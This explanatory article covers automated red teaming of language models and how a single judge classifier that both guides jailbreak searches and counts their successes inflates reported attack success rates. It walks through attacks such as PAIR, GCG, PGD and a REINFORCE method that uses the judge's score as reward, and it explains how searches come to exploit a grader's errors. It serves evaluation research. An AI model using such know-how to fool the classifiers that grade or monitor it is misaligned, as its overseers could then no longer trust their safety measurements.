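# Red teaming when the same classifier guides the attack and counts its successes

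## How an automated attack, a judge and a success rate fit together

Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its failures before anyone else does. Developers of large language models do it by trying to draw out replies that the models ought to refuse, such as help with fraud or abuse aimed at a particular person. People first wrote the prompts by hand, and many still do, but automated red teaming uses software that can write thousands more than a person could. Someone then has to read the replies, and because human reading is slow and expensive, researchers usually automate that step too, using a program called the judge. The judge takes a request and a reply, and labels the reply harmful or not.

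Judges are used to count successful attacks and also to guide them, because a program searching for a harmful reply needs some signal that it is getting closer. In many studies, one judge now does both. Every judge makes mistakes, and a search that keeps trying inputs until the judge accepts a reply may end up selecting replies that the judge wrongly counts as harmful. If so, published rates of harm are too high, and nobody can tell by how much from the rates alone.

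### One behaviour, from request to percentage

A benchmark supplies a list of harmful requests, called behaviours. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) used a list of 50, including a request for a letter making false accusations to someone's employer. The model under test, called the target model, will usually refuse if asked outright, so the attack rewords the request and sends the new version. The judge then compares the target's reply with the original request and returns a score. If the score is below a threshold, the attack revises its wording and tries again.

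PAIR, the attack introduced in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023), runs this loop with one language model as attacker, another as target and a judge that assesses the target's replies. Nguyen and colleagues ran a version in which the attacker pursued three lines of revision for up to three rounds each. The target therefore produced at most nine replies per behaviour, and fewer if the judge accepted one early.

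Suppose the judge rejects two replies and accepts the third. The search ends, and the behaviour counts as a success. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of behaviours that end this way:

ASR = (1/n) × Σᵢ 1[ J(qᵢ, yᵢₜ) = 1 for some t ≤ Kᵢ ]

Here n is the number of behaviours, qᵢ is a request, yᵢₜ is the target's reply on attempt t, J is the judge's verdict and Kᵢ is the number of attempts made. A behaviour counts as a success if the judge accepts one reply, however many it rejected before, and each success on a list of 50 behaviours raises the rate by two percentage points. An until-success protocol sets the cap on attempts so high that the search in effect continues until the judge accepts a reply. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) defines the rate more simply, as the percentage of test inputs that succeed, but it also uses a classifier to decide what counts as success.

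A judge can accept a reply that isn't harmful. Nguyen and colleagues also tried an attack that translates requests before sending them. The target's final reply to the employer request was a garbled restatement of the request in English, with no letter in it. A judge that only looks for refusal phrases would count that reply as a success.

### Three jobs for a judge

A judge can do three things in an automated attack. It supplies the objective when its scores determine which candidates the search improves. It acts as the stopping or selection rule when its verdict determines when the search ends or which of several replies to keep. It is the metric when its verdicts produce the published attack success rate (ASR). A judge that steers or stops the search is an in-loop judge, and a judge that produces the published ASR is the reporting judge. A shared judge fills both roles. A held-out judge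 has played no part in the search or in tuning it.

A judge can set the search's objective, decide when the search stops and supply the success metric, and using the same judge for any two of these jobs ties the search to the result. For example, one judge may supply both the objective and the metric while the search runs for a fixed number of rounds. Each round still moves the inputs towards whatever raises the judge's score, and the judge's errors can raise it as readily as real harm does.

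The same judge can both select an attack's best reply and measure its success, even when the attack involves no search. The translation attack put each request into four languages and collected a reply to each version. The language model Qwen3-30B, one of the judges in the study, scored all four replies and reported the highest score. It therefore had four chances per behaviour to err in the attack's favour.

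In the remaining pairing, the same scorer serves as the objective and the stopping rule, while a separate metric counts successes. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) follows this design. A fast scorer steers and stops the attack, then five language models from five vendors check every candidate success, and at least four must classify it as harmful. This guards much better against an inflated success rate, but the link between steering and stopping now lowers the rate. When the fast scorer accepts a worthless reply, the search can end there. The panel then rejects the reply, and a behaviour that a longer search might have elicited is counted as a failure. The panel also never receives replies that the fast scorer rejected.

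Benchmark designers have warned since at least 2024 against using the same classifier to guide an attack and to count its successes. Mazeika and colleagues forbid optimising against their test classifier, and they name PAIR among earlier methods that used one classifier for both purposes. *JailbreakBench* (2024) bars submissions from using its judge, to prevent overfitting. *ATTCK-R* (2026) still uses one judge both to give the attacker feedback during the conversation and to decide whether the attack succeeded. Nguyen and colleagues advise keeping the two roles apart where possible and disclosing any overlap. They disclose that in their own study Qwen3-30B helped to run two of the attacks that it later graded.

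### Counting a judge's mistakes

Most judges today are of two kinds. A trained classifier is a model whose weights someone has adjusted on labelled examples until it gives verdicts directly. A prompted judge is a general-purpose language model with written grading instructions. Three names recur in this literature:

- HarmBench supplies a trained classifier, a Llama 2 13B model fine-tuned to reproduce GPT-4's verdicts, which accepts a reply if the target clearly tried to do what the request asked.
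- StrongREJECT, from Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, gives a refusal zero and scores any other reply from 0 to 1 for how specific and convincing it is.
- JailbreakBench prompts Llama-3-70B, which its developers chose after comparing six candidate judges on 300 human-labelled examples.

These judges use different criteria for success. Malicious code that fails to run can pass under HarmBench's criterion, and a vague but willing reply can pass one judge and score near zero with another. Part of any gap between two judges therefore comes from their different definitions. A study can identify errors only by treating one verdict as the truth. This verdict, called the gold label, usually comes from people.

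Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, provides a worked case. Mu ran JailbreakBench's grading instructions, on a newer Qwen model, over 330 replies that human annotators had already labelled. None of the replies was an outright refusal, which makes the set harder than most. The published percentages imply these counts:

| | Humans: harmful | Humans: not harmful | Total |
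|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: harmful | 55 | 30 | 85 |
| Judge: not harmful | 18 | 227 | 245 |
| Total | 73 | 257 | 330 |

The 85 replies in the top row are the judge-positives. Precision is the share of them that are harmful, 55 of 85, or 65%. The remaining 35% is the false-discovery rate. Recall is the share of harmful replies that the judge labels harmful, 55 of 73, or 75%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless replies that it labels harmful, 30 of 257, or 12%.

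Overall accuracy here is 85.5%, and the judge would report 26% harmful where the humans found 22%. These rates are close even though more than a third of the judge's acceptances are wrong, because its 18 misses cancel most of its 30 false acceptances. The errors don't balance in the same way during a search, which tries again after a miss but stops after a false acceptance and counts it as a success.

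Even without a search, whether a judge's false positives and misses cancel out depends on the true success rate. *ATTCK-R* estimates a false-positive rate of about 0.12 and a miss rate of about 0.15 for its judge, from 279 conversations labelled by two doctoral students, and derives an error margin of about ±0.025 on its ASR. At these rates, the judge would count about 85% of real successes and 12% of failures as successes, so the expected reported rate is 0.12 + 0.73 × (true rate). The errors cancel exactly when the true rate is 44%, and the stated margin holds for true rates from about 35% to 54%. At a true rate of 10%, the same judge would report 19%.

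A judge's error rate can also differ widely from one set of replies to another. HarmBench's classifier agreed with human labels on 93% of its developers' validation set, but on only 78% of JailbreakBench's 300 examples.

### How independent a second judge can be

Grading the replies again with another judge helps only if that judge errs on different replies. The possibilities run roughly from no independence to the most that anyone can get:

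- Same weights. The reporting judge is the in-loop judge, and every mistake the search has found counts as a success.
- Same model family or training data. Souly and colleagues offer a small trained version of StrongREJECT, a Gemma 2B model that learned from the prompted version's labels and may well have learned its mistakes too.
- Different model, same rubric. Nguyen and colleagues gave StrongREJECT's instructions to Qwen3-30B. A new model brings new quirks, but the instructions still tell the judge to prefer the higher score when unsure.
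- Different model and different rubric. Fewer errors should carry over, at the price of some disagreement about what counts as success.
- Human graders. They disagree as well. On one set of 400 replies that Mu used, three annotators reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.823, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

HarmBench allows a rough check on the second of these levels. Besides the test classifier, Mazeika and colleagues released a validation classifier for use inside attacks, built on a different base model (Mistral 7B) but trained on half of the same examples. Against human labels, the test classifier made 41 errors and the validation classifier made 51, with 26 in common. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that the two were distinct enough to keep the test metric valid, which seems generous. On roughly 600 labelled replies, two judges with unrelated errors would share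 only three or four. Some extra overlap is expected because some replies are hard for any judge, but the test classifier also makes about half of the validation classifier's mistakes, so an attack that exploited the validation classifier would often fool the test classifier too.

### Where the arrangement began

Automated red teaming of chatbots with language models has used a shared judge from the start. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher model to write opening questions meant to provoke offensive replies from a chatbot built on the same model. Their judge was a 1.4-billion-parameter Gopher model fine-tuned on the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset, in which paid people try to provoke chatbots. On that dataset, its accuracy was 84.5% and its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was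 87.5%.

Perez and colleagues compared several ways of generating questions. The simplest sampled half a million from the model. The others used the classifier's scores. One used them to choose example questions for the prompt, another to choose questions for further training, and a third as the reward in reinforcement learning, which trains the model to score higher. They tried three strengths of a penalty that kept the reinforcement-learning versions close to their starting point. The same classifier counted the offensive replies for every method.

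| Method | Classifier's part in making the questions | Replies labelled offensive | Distinct three-word sequences in the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | none | 3.7% | 70.5% |
| Examples in the prompt | picks the examples | 7.7% | 66.8% |
| Further training | picks the training questions | 8.7% | 61.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, strong penalty | reward | 13.9% | 60.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, medium penalty | reward | 27.7% | 33.3% |
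| Reinforcement learning, weak penalty | reward | 42.3% | 23.3% |
| Human-written questions | none | 11.7% | 69.1% |

As the classifier plays a larger part in generating the questions, the measured success rate rises and the questions become less varied. In the highest-scoring set, 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", and most of those asked in some form what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it.

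These results don't prove that the success rate is inflated. A generator that had found an effective question would produce the same table, and a chatbot asked about invisibility could plausibly talk about spying on people. But three quarters of the questions share one theme, so if the classifier consistently misjudged replies on that theme, the error would affect most of the sample. The classifier's average accuracy on human-written dialogues could not reveal it.

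Perez and colleagues advised using other classifiers or people to validate what a classifier flags when it gives many false positives. They read and published many examples, but they reported no human-labelled rate to compare with the 42.3%. They did find one systematic error in the classifier. It labelled the generated questions offensive 3.5 times as often as the chatbot's replies, because the human provocateur had always spoken first in its training data. Inserting a "Hello" at the start of the dialogue removed the effect.

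In *No Offense Taken*, Srivastava, Ahuja and Mukku (2023) repeated the experiment with much smaller models, again using one classifier as both reward and metric. The share of offensive replies rose from 1.67% with plain sampling to 68.91% after the most successful reinforcement learning, and 83% of the trained generator's lines contained the same sexual word. Later attacks on safety-trained models also used a judge's score as their reward. Goodhart's law is the general worry that a measure stops measuring well once people optimise for it.

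To measure how much a shared judge inflates the ASR, an independent grader has to score the replies saved from the original attack, unchanged. Rerunning the attack with a different judge would not work, because the search would then produce different replies. Suppose a shared judge reports an ASR of 80%, and the grader confirms three quarters of the replies the judge accepted and finds no successes among those it rejected. The independent rate is then 60%, so the inflation is 20 percentage points. How large the inflation is in practice is an empirical question.

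## What probability theory predicts when a search selects on a judge's verdict

Elementary probability explains how a shared judge with a very low error rate can still badly inflate the success rate. The simplest case is an attack that gets one try per behaviour.

### One try per behaviour

Let a be the true success rate, meaning the share of behaviours for which that single reply is harmful, r the judge's recall and f its false-positive rate. Then:

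expected ASR = a × r + (1 − a) × f

The earlier calculation for *ATTCK-R*'s judge was a case of this formula.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, use the formula to show that one judge can make two equally safe systems look different. In their example, both systems give a harmful reply half the time, and the judge grades 80% of each system's replies correctly, but the expected ASR is 46% for one system and 60% for the other. Those figures imply that the judge has a recall of 76% and a false-positive rate of 16% on the first system's replies, and 90% and 30% on the second's. They also cite a real case in which earlier researchers found that their judges often mistook one kind of safe reply from Claude 2.1 for harm but rarely made that mistake with other models.

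With one try, false acceptances can add at most f, the fraction of harmless replies the judge accepts, to the true attack success rate (ASR). A judge that accepts 0.2% of harmless replies can therefore inflate the ASR by at most 0.2 percentage points.

### Trying until the judge accepts

Repeated tries remove that limit. Let p be the chance that any one try produces a harmful reply. Each try then ends in one of three ways: the judge accepts a harmful reply, with probability pr; it accepts a harmless one, with probability (1 − p)f; or it rejects the reply and the search continues. If these chances stay the same and the tries are independent, the probability that the judge accepts something within N tries is:

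reported success = 1 − (1 − pr − (1 − p)f)^N

For a behaviour that the target never fulfils, p is zero and the formula reduces to 1 − (1 − f)^N. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, a judge wrongly accepts 1% of harmless replies and the search gets 50 tries, so the search counts about 39.5% of such behaviours as successes.

A fuller example, again with invented numbers, has 100 behaviours. The target gives a harmful reply on 5% of tries for 40 of them and never does for the other 60. The judge has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.2%.

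| Tries allowed | Reported ASR | ASR with a perfect judge | Behaviours whose accepted reply is harmful | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.8 | 90% |
| 10 | 16.4% | 16.1% | 14.6 | 89% |
| 100 | 50.6% | 39.8% | 38.1 | 75% |
| 1,000 | 91.9% | 40.0% | 38.4 | 42% |

Every row uses the same judge. It looks excellent up to ten tries, and anyone who checked it there would probably approve it for use. At 1,000 tries, the measured attack success rate is 92%, but it would be 40% with a perfect judge. A target that never gave a harmful reply to any of the 100 behaviours would score 86% under the same protocol, so the published scores of a safe model and one with 40 real weaknesses would barely differ.

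Precision falls because the mix of behaviours still being searched changes. Among the 40 vulnerable behaviours, 96% of accepted replies are harmful however long the search runs. But the search gets an accepted reply for nearly all of them within 100 tries, and after that almost every new acceptance comes from the other 60. A reply that the judge accepts on the first try has a 90% chance of being harmful, compared with about 14% for one it accepts on the hundredth.

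Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan found the same pattern in computer programs (*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, 2024). They had language models write programs, treated a benchmark's ordinary unit tests as the judge, and used a much larger set of hidden tests as the gold label. Programs that passed the ordinary tests after more tries were more likely to be wrong. They attribute this to models solving the easy tasks within a few tries, which leaves the hard ones, where false acceptances are more common. They also built a two-group model much like the example above, using values measured for Llama 3.1 8B. In this model, 84% of programs accepted on the first try are correct, compared with 58% of those accepted on the second and 42% of those accepted on the third. Errors rose steeply for some language models and gradually for others, and they could not say why.

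Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar experiment, sending 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B without any attack. With one reply per request, none of their three judges counted any successes. With 100 replies per request, matching against refusal phrases gave an ASR of 100%, a trained classifier gave 80% and Qwen3-30B gave 50%. An informal manual check put the true figure at about 42%. So most of the rise under Qwen3-30B seems to be real, while more than half of the rise under phrase matching seems to come from judging errors.

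A false-positive rate of about 0.2% can be realistic over a whole search, although judges often do far worse on labelled test sets. *ATTCK-R* reports that its judge wrongly accepted 15 of 157 harmless conversations, or 9.6%, somewhat below the 0.12 used for its error margin. At 9.6%, ten independent tries would give a 63% chance of at least one false acceptance. The 12% for Mu's judge, however, comes from a set without outright refusals, which are easier to grade and make up most of a well-defended target's replies. If 98% of a target's harmless replies are refusals that the judge always rejects, and the judge wrongly accepts 12% of the rest, its false-positive rate over the whole search is 0.24%.

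This also means f depends on the attack as well as the judge. An attack that turned half of those refusals into vague, harmless compliance would raise f to about 6% without any change to the judge.

### If the errors cluster

The formula treats every try as a fresh draw, which is often wrong. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), a study of attacks that sample many times and keep the first success, argues that N tries count as N attempts only if the attack's wording varies between them or the target and its defences respond differently. Resending the same prompt to a target that always replies identically adds nothing. As a check, the study recommends dividing the number of distinct replies for each behaviour by N. In its main experiments, the median ratio was between 0.97 and 1.00.

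Passing that check doesn't make the judge's errors independent. Given a thousand fictional stories of the same kind, all worded differently, a judge may wrongly accept them all as real instructions or correctly reject them all.

Such clustering can greatly reduce the inflation. In the example above, suppose the judge's errors on the 60 hopeless behaviours all fall on six of them, where it accepts 2% of harmless replies. The average error rate is still 0.2%, and the one-try results don't change. After 1,000 tries, however, the reported ASR is 46% instead of 92%, and precision is 83% instead of 42%. More tries would add nothing, because the search has already found every available false success.

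Because (1 − f)^N is a convex function of f, the expected number of false successes for a given average error rate is highest when every behaviour has the same error rate, and any spread between behaviours lowers it. As N grows, this expected total approaches the number of behaviours with any chance of a false acceptance, which can't be worked out from the average error rate alone.

There is some evidence that errors cluster. Stroebl and colleagues found that their effect came largely from a subset of tasks with poor unit tests. That subset was not small, since on one of their two benchmarks the tests had a precision below 90% on 70 of 150 tasks.

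Success rates also vary widely between attacks. Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, generated 384 attacks and ran each 50 times. Many almost never succeeded, while a smaller group succeeded often. GPT-4o wrote the attacks, served as the target and judged the results, so a high success rate could mean that the target kept failing or that the judge kept making the same mistake.

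Chouldechova and colleagues showed how much this variation matters when an attack gets many tries. They sampled replies from two Llama 2 models under 49 settings, with 49 replies to each of 100 prompts per setting. The one-try ASR stayed near 20% under almost all the settings, but the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 tries rose with temperature, which controls how random replies are. It rose because many prompts moved from almost no chance of success to a small one, a change the one-try average didn't show. A judge's false-positive rate is also an average, so it can miss the same kind of change.

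### Selecting on noise

Some attacks keep the highest-scoring reply instead of stopping at the first accepted one. Decision analysts call the resulting bias the optimiser's curse (Smith and Winkler, 2006, *The Optimizer's Curse*). Someone who always chooses the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to fall short of that estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased, because the choice favours options whose value was overestimated.

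*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that the estimate for the option you choose is, on average, no lower than its true value. Your choice has an estimate at least as high as that of the truly best option, and a true value no higher. Its estimate must therefore exceed its true value by at least as much as the best option's estimate exceeds its own. That excess averages zero for the best option, so it averages at least zero for your choice.

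Ben-Haim also reproduces Smith and Winkler's figures for equally good options whose estimates have independent, normally distributed errors. The expected disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations of the error with three options, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. If the translation attack's four replies were equally harmful and Qwen3-30B's errors were independent and normally distributed, the reported score would be too high by about one standard deviation of the error on average.

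The effect is smaller when the judge's errors are correlated. If a judge overrates every reply by the same amount, choosing the highest adds no further bias. Real differences between the options also reduce the effect, but by less than Smith and Winkler first reported. Their *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) raised the expected disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54 for three options spaced one standard deviation apart.

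A related formula gives the true value to expect behind a given score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, write the score X̂ as the true value X plus independent noise Z, and derive:

E[X | X̂ = x̂] = E[X] + (x̂ − E[X] − E[Z]) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

The fraction at the end is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in harmfulness. If harmfulness and judge error vary equally, the fraction is one half, and a reply that scores four points above the mean has an expected harmfulness only two points above the mean. The formula is exact if X and Z are both normally distributed, and approximately right if X is normal and the noise is small and bounded.

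If this were the only problem, a higher score would always mean more harm on average. Selection would exaggerate the harm it found but would never make the replies less harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that whether this holds depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how often very large errors occur. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it does damage. Long tails favour the strong form. A plausible example is a judge that is usually accurate but occasionally gives nonsense a near-perfect score, because the top results of a large enough search would be mostly nonsense. Gao and colleagues saw true values fall after enough optimisation in their experiments, and concluded that some assumption behind the simple formula had failed.

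One result suggests that selection alone may matter little in some settings. Chouldechova and colleagues first had the same judge choose the best of many replies and grade it, then compared this with having a separate scorer choose the reply and the judge only grade it. Using a separate scorer lowered the attack success rate only modestly. But the scorer was trained in the same way as the judge, on different data from the same source, so it may have given high scores to many of the replies that the judge would wrongly accept. The attack also only resampled replies and never revised a prompt in response to a score.

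### Steering towards the judge's errors

Attacks that do revise their prompts can change the error rate itself. If p, r and f differ from one try to the next, the reported success rate for a behaviour becomes:

1 − the product over tries t of (1 − pₜrₜ − (1 − pₜ)fₜ)

In another invented example, the target never fulfils the behaviour, and the judge starts with a false-positive rate of 0.2%. Twenty passive tries give a 3.9% chance of a false success. If each revision instead raises the false-positive rate by a quarter, because the attack keeps whatever moved the judge towards a verdict of success last time, the rate reaches about 14% by the twentieth try and the overall chance is 51%. A passive search would need roughly 360 tries to reach the same chance. The number of tries is therefore a poor guide to how strongly a search has selected for its judge's errors.

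Steering can also make the published rate more accurate. If revisions raise the chance of real harm faster than the chance of a false acceptance, the search will often find a harmful reply before the judge makes a mistake. Probability theory can't determine whether steering will make the rate more or less accurate, because that depends on whether a given attack can more easily get past the target's training or fool the judge. The harder the target is to break, the more likely the search is to fool the judge first.

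Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe four ways in which optimising a measure can separate it from the goal. Each has a counterpart in red teaming:

- Regressional: choosing high scores also chooses positive errors. Resampling an unchanged prompt until the judge accepts is the plainest case.
- Extremal: the search reaches a region where the usual relationship between score and goal no longer holds, such as garbled text unlike anything the judge saw in training.
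- Causal: someone changes a feature that usually accompanies the goal without producing it. An attack may get the target to open with an eager phrase that often precedes harmful instructions, and then get no instructions.
- Adversarial: another party with its own aims exploits the measure. Attack developers who compete for the highest ASR have a reason to favour whatever the benchmark's judge accepts, even if they never intend to deceive anyone.

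The first two kinds need only selection, so they can affect even a passive search. A steered search is exposed to all four. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls the regressional kind the easiest to beat, because Bayesian statistics can correct for known noise, whereas the extremal kind involves a sharp change that is hard to anticipate from ordinary cases. Gao and colleagues left the adversarial kind out of their experiments because their models were too weak to manipulate a judge deliberately, but they warned that this might change.

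### When sharing a judge does no harm

Using the same judge to guide the search and count its successes would cause no problem if the judge never accepted a harmless reply that the search could reach. No judge of open-ended text meets that standard, but a weaker condition would be enough. Suppose the judge gives each reply a probability of being harmful, and that probability is correct for every reply the search can reach, given everything the search can use to choose between replies. Then the scores stay accurate on average, however the search chooses. If it selects 100 replies that each score 0.9, about 90 of them will be harmful.

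Smith and Winkler's remedy for the optimiser's curse works for the same reason. They advise combining each estimate with prior knowledge and choosing by the result, because adjusting the estimates for their likely error leaves no systematic error to select. Ben-Haim questions where anyone would get the necessary probability distributions in practice.

Counting every score above 0.5 as a full success would inflate the ASR even with this ideal judge. If a search stopped as soon as a reply scored 0.55, the ASR could be 100% when only 55% of the final replies were harmful. The average score of those replies would still give the correct rate.

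Developers usually check calibration, if at all, on a fixed set of labelled replies, which doesn't show that the judge is calibrated on the replies a search finds. For example, a judge might give a score of 0.8 both to clear instructions, which are always harmful, and to garbled text that repeats words from the request, which is always harmless. If four fifths of these replies in the validation set are clear instructions, the judge is perfectly calibrated on that set. But if a search produces mostly garbled text, its replies will still score 0.8 even though most of them are harmless.

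Validation sets are also too small to rule out the error rates that matter. If a judge makes no mistakes on 300 harmless replies, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 1% (at 95% confidence), the rate that produced 39.5% false successes in the 50-try illustration. The judge would have to grade nearly 60,000 harmless replies without an error to show, at the same confidence, that a search of 1,000 independent tries would falsely succeed on no more than 5% of hopeless behaviours. Even then, the result would apply only to replies like those in the validation set.

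Nguyen and colleagues therefore advise testing a judge in the role it will play, which means including selection in the test if the judge will select among replies. The one-try formula stays valid for any search, however long or heavily steered, if someone measures the judge's recall and false-positive rate on the search's final replies. Those measurements require gold labels from outside the loop. Stroebl and colleagues could see errors in the accepted programs only because they had the larger set of hidden tests. If the ordinary tests had been both judge and benchmark, every accepted program would have counted as correct.

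## Attacks that use the reporting classifier as their reward

Steering can make a published rate more or less accurate, depending on whether the search raises real harm or the judge's errors faster. This matters most when an attack maximises the reporting judge's own score. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) built such an attack in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* and argue that a serious test of a model needs one.

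### The case for matching the objective to the metric

Earlier attacks of this type use the target's weights but no judge during the search. They search for text to add to a harmful request so that the target is likely to begin its reply with a fixed phrase of agreement, such as "Sure, here is". The attacker hopes that once the target starts to comply, it will continue.

A model that opens with the phrase an attack aims for often doesn't go on to give a harmful reply. In one of Geisler and colleagues' examples, the search made Gemma 1.1 7B more than 60% likely to open with the chosen phrase, but the model then finished its reply harmlessly. Aiming for a fixed opening can also miss real weaknesses, because some models refused in their first sentences and then answered anyway. Because so many attacks aim for the same opening, developers may train their models to avoid it, which would make the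 models appear safer without removing the underlying weakness.

Security researchers call an attack's objective consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack. Even a perfect search can fail if the objective is inconsistent, so a low attack success rate (ASR) is then weak evidence of safety. Nasr and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly in *The Attacker Moves Second* that developers usually test defences against fixed lists of attacks or weak searches, when they should test against attackers who adapt to the defence.

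Attacks that aim for a fixed opening may understate a model's weaknesses. Geisler and colleagues' remedy is to search for whatever the judge will count as a success. The objective then matches the metric, but it tracks harm only as far as the judge is right, so the attack may overstate the model's weaknesses.

### How the judge's score becomes the reward

The attack looks for the prompt x with the highest expected reward over the replies y that the target might give:

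maximise over x: E[ R(y) ], where R(y) = σ( log P(yes | y) − log P(no | y) )

P(yes | y) is the probability that the judge outputs "yes", meaning that reply y is harmful, and P(no | y) is the probability of its most likely other answer. Applying the logistic function σ to the difference between their logarithms gives P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)). If the two probabilities are 0.6 and 0.3, the reward is 0.67. The reward exceeds one half exactly when the judge's answer is yes, which is also what the ASR counts, so the attack maximises a smooth version of the published ASR.

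Geisler and colleagues note that if the judge is well calibrated, the expected reward equals the probability of a harmful reply. The judge would have to be calibrated on the replies that the search reaches, which they didn't test. They did observe that the reward was almost always close to 0 or 1, which is evidence against calibration. A judge that is almost always certain is calibrated only if it is almost always right, and HarmBench's classifier was much less accurate than that on JailbreakBench's labelled examples.

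The attack uses REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement-learning method, to raise the expected reward. It samples a few replies, scores them, and favours prompt changes that make the better-scoring replies more likely and the others less likely. The target's weights stay fixed. The judge's scores also help decide which version of the prompt to keep. Only the stopping rule, a set number of steps, is independent of the judge.

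False acceptances have unusual influence here because, once the judge scores a reply as harmful, the search keeps that reply as an example and tries to make it more likely. If the judge was wrong, the search may spend its remaining steps reproducing the mistake. On Llama 3 8B, reusing replies this way raised the ASR from about 35% to 56%. It reached 73% when the search also learned from the target's single most likely reply.

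### Results with one judge in both roles

Geisler and colleagues tested the method on 200 HarmBench behaviours, with one trial each. The judge scored at most the first 128 tokens of a reply (about 100 words) during the search, and up to 512 for the final count. Only the target's most likely reply to the final prompt counted, so each behaviour had one chance at that stage.

They added the new reward to two existing attacks: Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which changes a prompt one token at a time, and Projected Gradient Descent (PGD), which adjusts all the tokens together. HarmBench's test classifier, the Llama 2 13B model, produced every rate in this table and also supplied the reward for GCG, which HarmBench's rules forbid.

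| Target | GCG, fixed opening | GCG, judge's score | PGD, fixed opening | PGD, judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57% | 88% | 56% | 82% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63% | 87% | 54% | 84% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32% | 56% | 17% | 22% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 73% | 57% | 69% |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86% | 95% | 87% | 94% |

With GCG, the average gain was 25 percentage points, and the rate on Llama 3 8B more than doubled. There is some reason to think that much of the gain on Llama 3 8B is real. Geisler and colleagues also ran GCG with the old objective but with openings tailored to that model, and the rate rose from 35% to 70%. The method for choosing those openings favours ones after which the target tends to comply, so it still depends partly on a judge, but no judge guides the search for the prompt itself. An attack much less exposed to the judge's errors therefore came within three points of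 the new one.

The same argument doesn't work for the hardest target, Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers, a defence that trains a model to disrupt its own internal processing when it begins to produce harmful text. The ASR rose from 2% with the old objective to 23% with the judge's score. The 50% reported in the abstract comes from a search that started from harmful replies already obtained from the undefended model, and it covers only behaviours on which an attack on that model had succeeded. In a fairer comparison, which used tailored openings, the old objective reached 14% and the new one 48%. Most of that gain appears only when the judge's score guides the search, and against a well-defended target the search may well find replies that the judge wrongly marks as harmful before it finds any that are harmful.

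### A related judge in the loop

For PGD, Geisler and colleagues used HarmBench's Mistral 7B validation classifier as the judge during the attack and kept the 13B classifier for the final count. They used the smaller classifier to save memory, not to separate the two roles. The average gain was 16 points, compared with 25 for GCG.

The base attacks also differ, so the nine-point difference doesn't measure inflation. On Llama 3 8B, PGD with a fixed opening already reached 57%, which left less room for improvement. On Llama 2 7B, even the in-loop judge's count rose only from 20% to 26%, so the small published gain is due to a weak search rather than a strict second judge. The two classifiers also share training examples and make many of the same mistakes.

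An appendix contains a better comparison, because it gives both classifiers' verdicts on PGD's replies at the same length. Averaged over the five targets, the rates are:

| Judge and length of reply | Fixed opening | Judge's score | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B (in-loop), 128 tokens | 56% | 74% | 18 |
| Llama 2 13B (reporting), 128 tokens | 53% | 62% | 9 |
| Llama 2 13B (reporting), 512 tokens | 54% | 70% | 16 |

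At 128 tokens, the gain measured by the reporting judge is only about half the gain measured by the in-loop judge. The gap between the two judges was 3 points on replies from the old objective and 13 points on replies from the new one. On Gemma 1.1 2B, the in-loop judge accepted 96% and the reporting judge 70%. This pattern would be expected if the search had exploited some errors that only the Mistral classifier makes. Errors that both classifiers make would still affect the reporting judge's figure.

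In the last row, the reporting judge accepts 70% at 512 tokens, so some replies may have become harmful only after the 128th token, and the Mistral classifier may have been right to accept their openings. The Llama 3 8B results show how hard this is to confirm. At 128 tokens, the new objective barely changed the in-loop judge's acceptance rate (59% to 60%) and lowered the reporting judge's (55% to 48%). The published rise from 57% to 69% depends entirely on text after the 128th token, which the search never scored.

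For GCG, Geisler and colleagues compared the 128-token and 512-token rates and found "almost flawless generalization". But the same classifier scored the replies at both lengths, so the comparison tests only whether a success still counts as one when the reply is longer.

### What the sampled replies look like

Geisler and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's shortcomings affect their attack, but they report no systematic issues. As evidence, they show 35 randomly chosen replies that the judge accepted, about seven for each of the five targets, out of roughly 800 successes with GCG. Each reply is cut to its first six lines. Even if all 35 were plainly harmful, the false-discovery rate could be as high as 8% (at 95% confidence).

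They are not all plainly harmful. Asked about downloading pirated files without getting caught, Gemma 1.1 2B recommended legal content and warned against copyrighted material. The visible part of a ransom note is two headings and a salutation, which is too little to judge whether the note is harmful.

The examples from the circuit-breaker model are worse. One reply to a request about malicious software starts with a refusal, offers some general instructions and then breaks down into stray letters. Another ends in a long run of repeated short words. Geisler and colleagues mention this stuttering. Any clear attempt to fulfil the request counts as a success under HarmBench's criterion, so some of these replies may qualify, but few readers would call them dangerous.

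### A scoring guide that learns from the reported labels

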